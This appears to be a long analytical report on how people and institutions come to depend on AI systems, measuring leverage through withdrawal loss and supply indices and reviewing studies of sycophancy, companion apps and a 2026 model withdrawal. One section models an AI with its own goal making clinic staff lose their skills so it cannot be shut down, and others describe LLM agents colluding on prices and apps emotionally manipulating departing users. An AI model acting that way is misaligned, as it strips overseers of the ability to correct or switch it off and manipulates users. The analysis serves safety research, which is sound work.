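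By the formula for a profit-maximising firm, an elasticity of 0.7 or 0.78 would imply a Lerner index above 1, which is impossible unless costs are negative. A firm facing such demand could raise its price, sell slightly less and earn more. Lisk suggests that developers may be keeping prices low on purpose, to attract users who will later find it hard to leave. They would then have market power they have not yet used, as A does. Zhang and colleagues think their own estimate may be too low, because expensive models can have advantages that benchmarks don't measure. Their median gross margin of 73% would imply an elasticity of about 1.4, and their various methods give price coefficients from 0.69 to about 2. With a range that wide, nobody can yet tell how much unused power AI companies have.

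#### Shared suppliers

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) describes a 2024 European Commission analysis that looked beyond the models themselves and identified access to key inputs, partnerships, cloud services and distribution as possible sources of market power. Several models may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier, so a customer can have less choice than the number of models suggests. *Artificial Intelligence* puts the combined share of the three largest cloud companies at 63%. That figure alone cannot show whether any of them is pivotal, which also depends on how much spare capacity the others have.

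### Where an AI supplier differs from a firm

Economists can often infer power from prices because they expect a firm with power to use it to make money. An AI system might have other aims. If A wanted patient data or an end to its weekly audits, it could keep its fee at 40 indefinitely. An economist could add the cost of such concessions to the price. If having to share data cost the clinic 3 a day, the full price would be 43 and the Lerner index 3/43, or about 0.07. But this works only once A has made the demand and somebody has put a value on the data.

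Much AI use is also free. A 5% increase on a price of zero is still zero, and calculating the Lerner index would require dividing by zero. The 2023 guidelines partly solve this by letting authorities consider other ways the terms could worsen, such as lower quality. An authority could ask how many people would leave a free chatbot if it became slower or showed more advertisements, though there is no obvious equivalent of a 5% price rise for quality.

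Trust makes it harder to decide what counts as spare capacity. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than proprietary models with similar benchmark scores, but accounted for only about a quarter of usage in December 2025. They suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences, or that users worry about privacy, reputation and support. If a clinic would never send its scans to an unfamiliar company, that company's capacity shouldn't count in the clinic's residual supply index. The price gap shows how much extra customers already pay for the model they prefer, but it doesn't measure the remaining withdrawal loss, which depends on how much more they would pay before leaving.

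The residual supply index transfers best to AI systems, because it requires no assumption about what the supplier wants and still works when the service is free. Its main weakness is that it measures only quantity, so it misses changes in quality. If incompatible records reduced the value of B's work from 9 to 7, A's index would stay at 1.6. If the staff could still read 60 scans but had begun to miss more tumours, the index would stay at 0.6.

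A researcher could correct this by weighting each scan by its value to the clinic and ignoring capacity beyond what the clinic needs. The index would then be

V(without)/V(with)

or 0.9, 0.6 and 0 at the three stages. The ratio is easier to compare between customers of different sizes than withdrawal loss is, but it leaves out the stakes. When an outbreak doubles the value of every scan at stage 2, the ratio is still 0.6, while the withdrawal loss doubles from 4 to 8. It would be best to report both.

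To calculate the index, the clinic would need to know how many scans need reading, who else could read them to an acceptable standard, how much spare capacity each of them has, and how quickly they could start. It would also need to know how many other customers would compete for that capacity if A withdrew. Suppliers can provide most of this information, but the clinic's own capacity may be the hardest to estimate, since staff who have stopped practising may not know how much skill they have lost. A manager who relied on an old figure of 60 scans would still calculate an index of 0.6 at stage 3, when the true figure is 0. Grid operators handle a similar problem by making power stations demonstrate their output, and a clinic could have its staff read a day's scans without A.

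## Does it matter whether people depend on one AI system or on AI in general?

A clinic might be able to replace any one AI system within a day and still be unable to read scans without AI. It is less clear whether the clinic depends on "AI" in Emerson's sense, because Emerson's relation holds between two parties, one of which must be able to grant or refuse something. Builders may badly need loans, for example, but only a particular lender can refuse them one.

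### One model, one company, several companies, all AI

Suppose the clinic's staff have lost their skill, but the clinic has alternatives to A. A's company also sells an older model, worth 9.5 a day to the clinic. B is still available and worth 9, although B's company and A's rent their computers from the same cloud provider. An open model, C, which the clinic could download and run on its own machines, would be worth 7.

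| What becomes unavailable | Best remaining option | Fallback | Withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | The older model | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything from A's company | B | 9 | 1 |
| Everything on the shared cloud | C | 7 | 3 |
| All AI | Nobody | 0 | 10 |

As long as A keeps working, the clinic would lose nothing if B, C or the older model disappeared. Its losses from each of the four models disappearing separately therefore add up to only 0.5, but it would lose 10 if all four disappeared at once. The gap comes from competition, since each model is easy to replace only because the others exist.

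A's company can withdraw both its models, so the clinic would accept a demand from it that left the clinic worse off by less than 1. The cloud provider could get almost 3. But nobody can use the loss of 10 this way, because no supplier can take back the clinic's copy of C. The clinic would lose the full 10 only through something like a long power cut or a law against reading scans with AI.

Dependence on AI in general gives someone leverage only if the suppliers act together or one authority can stop them all. AI systems can also fail together because they are alike, which may do as much damage without giving anyone leverage.

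### Acting together

Three equally good suppliers, each worth 10 to the clinic, could demand almost nothing while they competed. If they all agreed to demand 9, the clinic would accept, because it would still keep 1. Suppose the three shared their customers equally, so that each received an average of 3 per clinic per day. One that secretly asked for slightly less could take almost 9 for a day, but would get nothing afterwards if the others went back to competing. With a discount factor of γ per day, keeping to the agreement pays when

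3/(1 − γ) ≥ 9, or γ ≥ 2/3

With n suppliers, the condition is γ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten suppliers. Most businesses care nearly as much about tomorrow as about today, so this is easy to satisfy in theory. In practice, the suppliers would also have to agree on terms, notice secret discounts and keep newcomers out. And if the clinic could run C itself, the suppliers together could get no more than 3.

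AI agents can reach something like this agreement without being told to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had agents built on language models set prices in simulated markets. Their instructions were to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but the agents soon charged more than competition would have allowed. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how much more they charged. The simulated buyers followed a fixed formula and no new supplier could enter, so the agents could keep prices high more easily than real suppliers could.

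Choudhury and colleagues' agents also coordinated in a way that harmed outsiders, doing each other favours that hurt an absent team. In neither experiment could agents withhold a service from people who needed it. The experiments are therefore evidence that agents can coordinate against a third party, but not that they would use people's dependence to do so.

Copies of one model may not need an agreement to act together. If copies of A read scans for a thousand clinics, and all of them would respond to the same circumstances in the same way, we can reasonably treat them as a single party.

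### Failing together

A clinic might have both A and B read every scan, so that one catches what the other misses. If each misses a proportion p of tumours, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (rho), the proportion that both miss is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Suppose p is 5%. If the misses are independent, the two systems together miss 0.25% of tumours, or 1 in 400. If the correlation is 0.5, they miss 2.6%, about ten times as many. If the correlation is 1, they miss 5%, and the clinic gains nothing from the second reading.

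*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This is worrying for anyone who uses one good model to check another, because both may make the same mistake.

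Still, AI systems that give the same wrong answers on a test may not fail together in a hospital. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same models, infrastructure or decision processes, but they don't test this possibility.

Shared flaws also make a fallback worth less when people most need it. If the clinic drops A because A has started to miss one kind of tumour, and B misses the same kind, B is no longer worth 9. The shared flaw gives nobody leverage unless someone knows about it and can exploit it. They could then threaten sabotage, and a second supplier would be little protection.

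### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 that an authority outside the supplier can also withdraw a model. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to selected organisations. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order cited national security without giving details, and that the company believed the concern was a "jailbreak", a way to bypass the model's safeguards.

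Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, these were the first export controls the United States had applied to an AI model instead of to chips. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls after a review. Access returned the next day.

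#### What users did

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so users were in the position described in the table's first row. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, and new ones started on the user's default model or Claude Opus 4.8, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software had to change that software to use another model.

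*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. It tracked their pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) and whether each was merged within seven days. The share of the Fable 5 users' pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82% before the suspension to under 1% during it, when 75% named Opus 4.8.

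Access to Fable 5 raised the proportion of requests merged by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The programmers opened about as many requests during the suspension (5.0 a day) as before Fable 5 came out (4.8) and after the suspension ended (5.2). Once Fable 5 was back, only 27% of their requests named it. Opus 4.8 seems to have been a good fallback for this work, although it had scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on a leading coding test.

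The study probably underestimates what some users lost. Programmers were already getting 93% of their requests merged before the release, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of requests, they had merged 95% themselves, so a merge mainly shows that the programmer thought the work was finished, not how long it took. The users had also had Fable 5 for only three days, hardly long enough to rebuild their work around it. Most importantly, they switched from one AI model to another, so the results can't show what they would have lost without AI.

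Security specialists had alternatives too. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 100 of them said that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws and that many of them regularly used other models. They also called it dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without good reason. The signatories wanted the order lifted, so they had a motive to play down how unusual the model was. But their two claims are compatible, because someone can have a decent fallback and still lose something by switching to it.

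Some businesses looked for suppliers that nobody could switch off. 李 (2026), in *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*, from the Chinese trade press, reports that shares linked to Chinese open-model developers rose sharply on the Monday after the order, as investors turned to models that companies could run themselves. Finding a new alternative is one of Emerson's ways to restore balance, and C gives the clinic the same protection.

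#### How far one authority can reach

A government's reason for withdrawing one model may apply equally to the models that people would use instead. If the government bans certain abilities, a fallback with the same abilities is not much use. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what had caused the alarm, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

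According to Lawfare, the government at first had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. But two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated this as answering whether Anthropic was being singled out. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that the administration approved a broad release in July, and argues that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat to other developers. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI itself said the government had requested the limited release.

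So one authority had held back two leading competitors' new models within a month. That is far from controlling AI in general. OpenAI's users had to wait for a model they had never had, which is a smaller loss than losing one they relied on. Older models kept running, and an American order cannot easily stop a company from running a copy of a Chinese model on its own server.

The legal limits are unclear. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls export control law a strained fit for the June order, partly because in 2025 the government rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's similar argument that the state has enormous power here but no coherent framework for using it. The government later drew up a framework for new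 models but did not publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

### Who holds the power, the system or its operator?

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June because the government told it to. The model itself did not refuse to serve anyone. If power belongs to whoever can grant or refuse service, the model had none in this episode, while the company and the government each had a veto.

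When a company and a government can each block a model, the most they can take from a user between them is what the user would lose without it. If the clinic would lose 10 without A, and A's company already takes 6, a government that could also block A could get at most 4 from the clinic. In June, the government's leverage was mainly over the company, which stood to lose its customers' business. In this way, users' dependence on a model can make its developer more dependent on the state, even if the state never asks the users for anything.

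The philosopher Jonne Maas places the power with people too. Maas applies Castelfranchi's theory of dependence and argues that end-users of an AI system, such as one that predicts risks, depend on its developers and on the organisations that deploy it, because end-users rely on the system to reach their goals. On this account, the wrong is domination, because the developers and organisations don't have to answer to the people they affect, however well they treat them. Maas therefore proposes holding developers and organisations to account, both through institutions and within particular projects.

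This seems right for a system that its operator can replace or retrain at will. Even a refusal that appears to come from the system may reflect its operator's choices. Hua notes that in one coding test, about one in five runs with Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. Anthropic had designed the safeguards behind those refusals.

If a system could refuse service against the wishes of the company operating it, Maas's account would need to include the system as another party. The system's leverage would depend on how long the company took to restore the service. At stage 3, the clinic loses 10 a day, so it could lose 20 in total if the company could replace the system in two days. If the company itself refused, and the staff needed 90 days to relearn how to read scans, the clinic would lose 900. The system could have nearly as much leverage as the company only if the company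 couldn't override it or depended on it too heavily to try.

### When institutions need people less

Institutions also depend on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not work without human participation. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, who may lose influence even if no AI system tries to take it.

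In Emerson's terms, people's power over the state equals the state's dependence on them. Imagine a state that collects 100 a year when its people work and 10, from its mines, when they don't. The people could cost it 90 by refusing to work. AI then raises the total to 200, of which the state could collect 190 without anyone's work. The people may be richer too, but a general strike would now cost the state only 10. They lose leverage because the state's fallback got better, whereas the clinic became more dependent because its own fallback got worse.

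The difference between depending on one supplier and depending on a whole category also applies to workers. A state depends far more on workers as a group than on any one of them, and they turn this into leverage through unions, strikes and protest. Like AI suppliers, workers have to act together to use that leverage, and AI can weaken it by replacing enough of them to make a strike harmless.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses in one area can cause losses in another. For example, people with less economic power have less influence over politics, and a state that needs them less may do less to protect their income.

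#### Objections

Institutions also serve many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners and children receive expensive care in most rich countries because of votes, laws, affection and a sense of duty. Norway has earned a lot of money from oil and is still a democracy. These examples show that a state's need for labour is not the only thing that protects people, but they don't show what would happen if that need disappeared. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and most pensioners live among working relatives who would object if the state abandoned them. Votes and laws also depend on officials, police and soldiers to carry them out, and AI could replace many of these people too.

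People might instead keep their influence by owning the AI systems or the companies that run them. Shareholders can live well without working, but courts and governments have to enforce their ownership. Owners would therefore still need these institutions to respect their rights after the institutions had stopped needing their labour. Widespread ownership would probably help more than ownership by a few, because a government would then have to oppose most of the population to seize their shares.

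People may also still have paid work even if AI is better at everything, provided AI capacity is limited and has more valuable uses elsewhere. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody will have a job, but a weaker one to the claim about leverage, because leverage depends on how much employers would lose if people stopped working. In the example, the state would still gain 10 from its people's work and might pay for it, but it could manage without that work.

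Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment. People may still have the right to decide, other systems they could use, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why each of these would fail. Bales asks for a similar explanation from those who argue that economic relationships with AI will disempower people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, but their mostly conceptual argument doesn't establish how quickly the process would run or whether people would notice in time to stop it.

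People can also remain valuable as a fallback against AI suppliers. If A's operator takes as much as it can from the clinic, staff who can still read scans save the clinic about 6 a day, even on days when they read none. They need to stay in practice for this to work.

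## Would an AI system have reason to make people depend on it?

If the clinic's staff stop practising, A gains leverage without having tried to. But an AI system might also act in ways that make people more dependent, for any of three reasons. It might plan ahead and work out that people are less likely to switch it off if they need it. Its developers might train it on users' approval, which could give it habits that deepen reliance without any planning. Or a company might design its product to stop customers from leaving. Someone monitoring the system's reasoning might discover a plan, but would find nothing suspicious if the behaviour came from training or the company's design.

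### Being needed as protection

An AI system might plan to make people depend on it so that they are less able to shut it down. An old argument holds that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on, because it can't achieve most goals once somebody has switched it off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". A system that people could not do without would have some protection from shutdown, without having to disobey anyone or disable its off switch. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and the physical access to stop a system, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

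*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that this argument needs substantial extra assumptions before it supports predictions of catastrophe. Even if staying on is useful for most goals, a system would not necessarily go to disastrous lengths to do so. Making people dependent is a much milder step, so predicting it requires weaker assumptions. It would still have to serve the system's goals better than its other options.

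Suppose that at stage 2, A has a goal of its own and makes progress worth 1 towards it in every year that it runs. After one year, the clinic reviews A. There is a 50% chance that the review turns up a problem, and living with the problem would cost the clinic an amount that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 a day. The clinic keeps A if this cost is less than its withdrawal loss, W. A's chance of surviving the review is therefore

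s = 1 − 1/2 × (1 − W/10)

This is 70% at stage 2, where W is 4, and 100% at stage 3, where W is 10. If A survives, it runs for another T years, so its expected progress is 1 + sT.

Before the review, A has time to do one of two things. It can acquire a new capability that speeds up its progress by a fraction k, or it can take over the work that keeps the staff in practice, so that they lose their skill. Removing the staff's skill pays more when

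1 + T > (1 + k) × (1 + 0.7T)

| What A does | Chance of surviving the review | Expected progress if T = 1 | Expected progress if T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 1.7 | 8 |
| Acquires a capability that speeds it up by 20% | 70% | 2.04 | 9.6 |
| Acquires a capability that speeds it up by 50% | 70% | 2.55 | 12 |
| Removes the staff's skill | 100% | 2 | 11 |

With ten more years to run, A does better by removing the clinic's fallback unless the capability would speed it up by more than 37.5%.

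A penalty on A's own options could steer A towards making the clinic dependent on it. Suppose the designers penalise A for acquiring capabilities, using a measure that counts only what A can do and leaves out what the clinic would accept. A's score on this measure is the same before and after the staff lose their skill. Without the penalty, A would choose the 50% capability, because 12 is more than 11. If the penalty for the capability is greater than 1, A removes the staff's skill instead.

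### When the incentive fails

The incentive is weaker if A doesn't look far ahead. If A had only one more year to run, it would prefer even the 20% capability to removing the staff's skill. A system that cared only about finishing today's scans would gain nothing from being needed next year.

A also has little to gain by making people depend on it if they already trust it, because it is then in little danger. If a review had only a 10% chance of finding a problem, A would survive 94% of the time at stage 2, and a capability that sped it up by 6% would be worth slightly more than removing the fallback.

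Suppose the clinic's manager notices what is happening to the staff and signs up a new supplier as good as B. The withdrawal loss falls to 1 and A's chance of surviving falls to 55%, so its expected progress over the longer period is 6.5, less than if it had left the staff alone. If the chance of this happening is above 31%, A does better with the 20% capability, and if it is above 67%, A does better to do nothing.

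If A's company can install a new version that serves the clinic equally well, the clinic loses nothing by dropping the old one, so A's chance of surviving is 50% whether or not the staff can read scans. If the new version has the same goal, replacement may not set that goal back, but the clinic would still be more likely to keep one of the two versions if it couldn't go back to its staff. So replacement by copies protects the clinic only if the copies don't pursue a shared goal.

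Developers can also train against the behaviour. In this example, a penalty of 0.5 for each unit of daily fallback that A removes would total 3 if A removed the staff's skill, which cancels the gain over doing nothing. Somebody would have to keep measuring what the staff can do, and the training would have to work even when nobody is monitoring A.

A could also make itself needed by being very useful, a more benign route that would leave the clinic with its staff's skill. If the 20% capability also made A's service worth 13 to the clinic instead of 10, the withdrawal loss would rise from 4 to 7. A's chance of surviving would rise to 85% and its expected progress to 11.4, more than it could get by removing the staff's skill. Many systems may find it easier to become needed by being useful than by removing people's skills.

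### Learning to deepen reliance

Training can produce similar behaviour in a system with no long-term goal. Developers often train a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then reward the assistant for answers it scores highly. People usually rate an answer or a conversation soon after reading it, so their ratings don't reflect what they might lose months later.

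Much of the evidence concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter people too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with people giving advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a less sycophantic chatbot. Those with the sycophantic one became surer they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again, by about half a point on a seven-point scale according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

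These results support the training route because they show that users reward behaviour that brings them back. They don't establish that users come to need the chatbot, since each person had only one conversation, and intending to return is very different from being unable to leave.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, looked for changes in people's alternatives to a chatbot. They assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to a group without one. Most people still preferred to get advice from friends and family rather than a chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-life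 social contacts (5.51 compared with 5.70). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the sycophantic group still had others to turn to, though it may have come to find their company less satisfying.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. A developer who trained on such choices would probably get a more sycophantic system, even without intending to.

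#### Wanting more and liking less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that tracked how users' attachment grew. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. The most relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotion and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

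At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and 3 points more reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. They were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, though their emotional and social health was no better.

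About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more will develop this pattern. The effects were strongest when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking, and people reacted against the most effusive version.

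The trial supports one step in the training route. Relationship-seeking behaviour is most appealing in first conversations, so developers who collect ratings then will overestimate how much people will like it later. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking had risen by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale. This fits the training route, but companies that wanted friendlier products could have produced the same trend deliberately. The researchers chose the model's behaviour in the trial, so the model had no opportunity to learn that attachment was useful.

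Attachment also changes what counts as an alternative. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) concludes that knowing about alternatives doesn't prevent emotional attachment to a particular AI system, though Komissarov initially hoped that teaching people about a range of AI tools would protect them from relying on one. In Emerson's terms, an alternative reduces dependence only if it offers what the person wants, and someone attached to one companion may not want another.

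### Evidence from real conversations

Experiments can show how a behaviour affects people, but not how common it is. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They used Claude to classify the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale.

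Sharma and colleagues looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe form, found in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The severe forms of the other two each occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. When moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one of the three, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

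Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their values. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. These rates are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

Disempowerment in this sense is different from dependence. Sharma and colleagues don't count people as disempowered because they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, though such people may still depend heavily on GPS. The classification includes "reliance and dependency" as a separate factor that may make disempowerment more likely, and its severe level covers people who say they can't get through the day without the AI. Among conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter involved people whose other sources of support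 had collapsed, were estranged or had been rejected. Some users worried about message limits or losing a conversation. These people come closest to dependence in Emerson's sense. But a single conversation can't show whether Claude contributed to the loss of those alternatives or whether people turned to Claude because they had lost them.

#### A rising trend with an uncertain cause

Sharma and colleagues studied changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though the rate stayed below 10%. People were discussing more high-risk topics by the end, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics can't fully explain the increase.

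The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to the new models, because it continued gradually over several months and has other possible causes. Users may have become more willing to disclose personal problems. Or, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, users may have sent fewer ratings about those mistakes, leaving a larger proportion about personal matters.

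#### Do ratings reward it?

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of all three forms. Approval was well below average when people had apparently acted against their values. It was still above average when they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model would pass this bias on. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had a Claude preference model pick the best from larger and larger samples. The proportion of disempowering answers did not change much as the samples grew. This weakens the case that training on approval caused such answers, at least for that model. The result is still not very reassuring, because a model trained to favour helpful, honest and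 harmless answers did not discourage disempowering ones.

### Designing for retention

A company has a more obvious reason than its AI system does to want dependent users, because those users keep paying or seeing advertisements. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 short conversations per app, ending each by saying it was leaving.

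Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37.4% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others suggested that the companion would suffer. The sixth app, Flourish, never responded manipulatively. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, focuses on wellbeing and was the only one without paid extras.

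The contrast suggests that business incentives matter, but six apps are too few to be sure. The audit also can't show whether a company wrote the behaviour into its product, trained a model on how long users stayed, or let a character imitate clingy people in fiction. The audit is therefore evidence for the company route, though the training route may also have contributed.

De Freitas and colleagues next had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. If the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Curiosity explained much of this effect, and enjoyment explained none of it. Some other tactics worked partly by making people angry. In another experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say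 they would stop using the app, especially when the companion was needy or coercive. Because a tactic that prolongs a conversation can also drive people away from the app, a company that wanted lasting dependence would probably avoid the cruder ones.

Time spent with a chatbot is also a poor measure of dependence because it is unclear which causes the other. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so dependence may have caused the heavy use.

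In the randomised comparison, however, people given an expressive voice chatbot used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, yet were less emotionally dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. This advantage faded with heavy use. The trial gives little direct support to the idea that companies create dependence by designing for longer use, since the design people used longest was not simply the one that made them most dependent.

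These studies show that people like some behaviour that may deepen reliance, that real products behave this way, and that companies can profit from it. None of them shows an AI system making people dependent as a means to something else. For the planning route, there is so far only an argument and some conditions under which it would work.

### Histories that users cannot take with them

A product can become harder to leave because it holds the user's history, as with the clinic's old records. Dorri and Zwick apply Emerson's theory and treat access to that history as a resource the company controls. People who rely on an assistant to track their plans and preferences may also stop doing so themselves.

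Suppose two assistants are each worth 10 a month to a new user, and each month of stored history adds 0.1 to the monthly value of the assistant that has it. After two years with one assistant, staying is worth 12.4 a month and switching is worth 10, so the withdrawal loss has risen from 0 to 2.4. If the user has also stopped keeping notes, a new assistant might be worth only 9 at first, and the loss would be 3.4. Of that loss, 2.4 comes from the assistant becoming more useful and 1 from the user becoming less able to manage without it.

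Dorri and Zwick expect such costs to help the leading companies keep their customers, and propose giving users the right to move their histories to a competitor. In the example, this would remove the whole loss if the competitor could use the records equally well. It would also leave the assistant just as helpful, which makes it more attractive than limiting what the assistant remembers.

Kirk and colleagues provide a partial test, because they randomly gave some participants a model that remembered earlier conversations. People noticed the memory, but it had little effect on most measures of attachment. But the trial lasted only four weeks, and nobody had to choose between keeping their assistant and starting again with a different one. Memory may do more to make switching assistants harder than to increase emotional attachment.

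### What developers ask of their models

Developers have begun to write rules about reliance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the company's public description of intended model behaviour around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another, care, includes doing work that people can rely on.

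A model that followed both aims could become more useful without making people's fallback worse. The aims conflict when the most convenient help also stops people from practising. If the clinic's manager asks A to take over the staff's last few scans, the manager's intent is a reason to agree, but concern for the staff's abilities is a reason to at least raise that concern first.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters especially for reliance, because a single request is usually harmless and any problem is in the pattern of requests. OpenAI also describes its new guidance on agency as a default, and lets developers direct their own applications within the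 boundaries it sets. How well the guidance protects users of a companion app will depend on how far the app's developer can depart from it.

Anthropic addresses reliance more directly in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The company asks Claude not to encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it, but should also care whether they have other sources of support.

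This test separates ordinary convenience from reliance that people regret, but it is hard to apply to a gradual loss. The clinic's manager might endorse each transfer of work to A and still not endorse a clinic where nobody else can read a scan. To apply the test properly, Claude would have to ask the manager about the whole series of transfers and know how much skill the staff had left.

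## Is dependence on an aligned AI system a safety problem?

If A were aligned, meaning it reliably pursued what the clinic wanted from it, it would not use its leverage against the clinic, however high the withdrawal loss rose. It would never demand patient data or refuse to work in order to end the weekly audits. But at stage 3 the clinic would still lose 10 a day if A stopped for some other reason, and the clinic might put up with A's faults because it could not manage without A.

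### The case for harmless dependence

Most people in rich countries would be in serious trouble after a week without electricity, but few would give it up to become less dependent. They also depend on surgeons and on the companies that make vaccines. Dependence often comes with a large benefit. Withdrawal loss rises whenever a service improves, so a rule against high withdrawal losses would forbid some of the most useful services.

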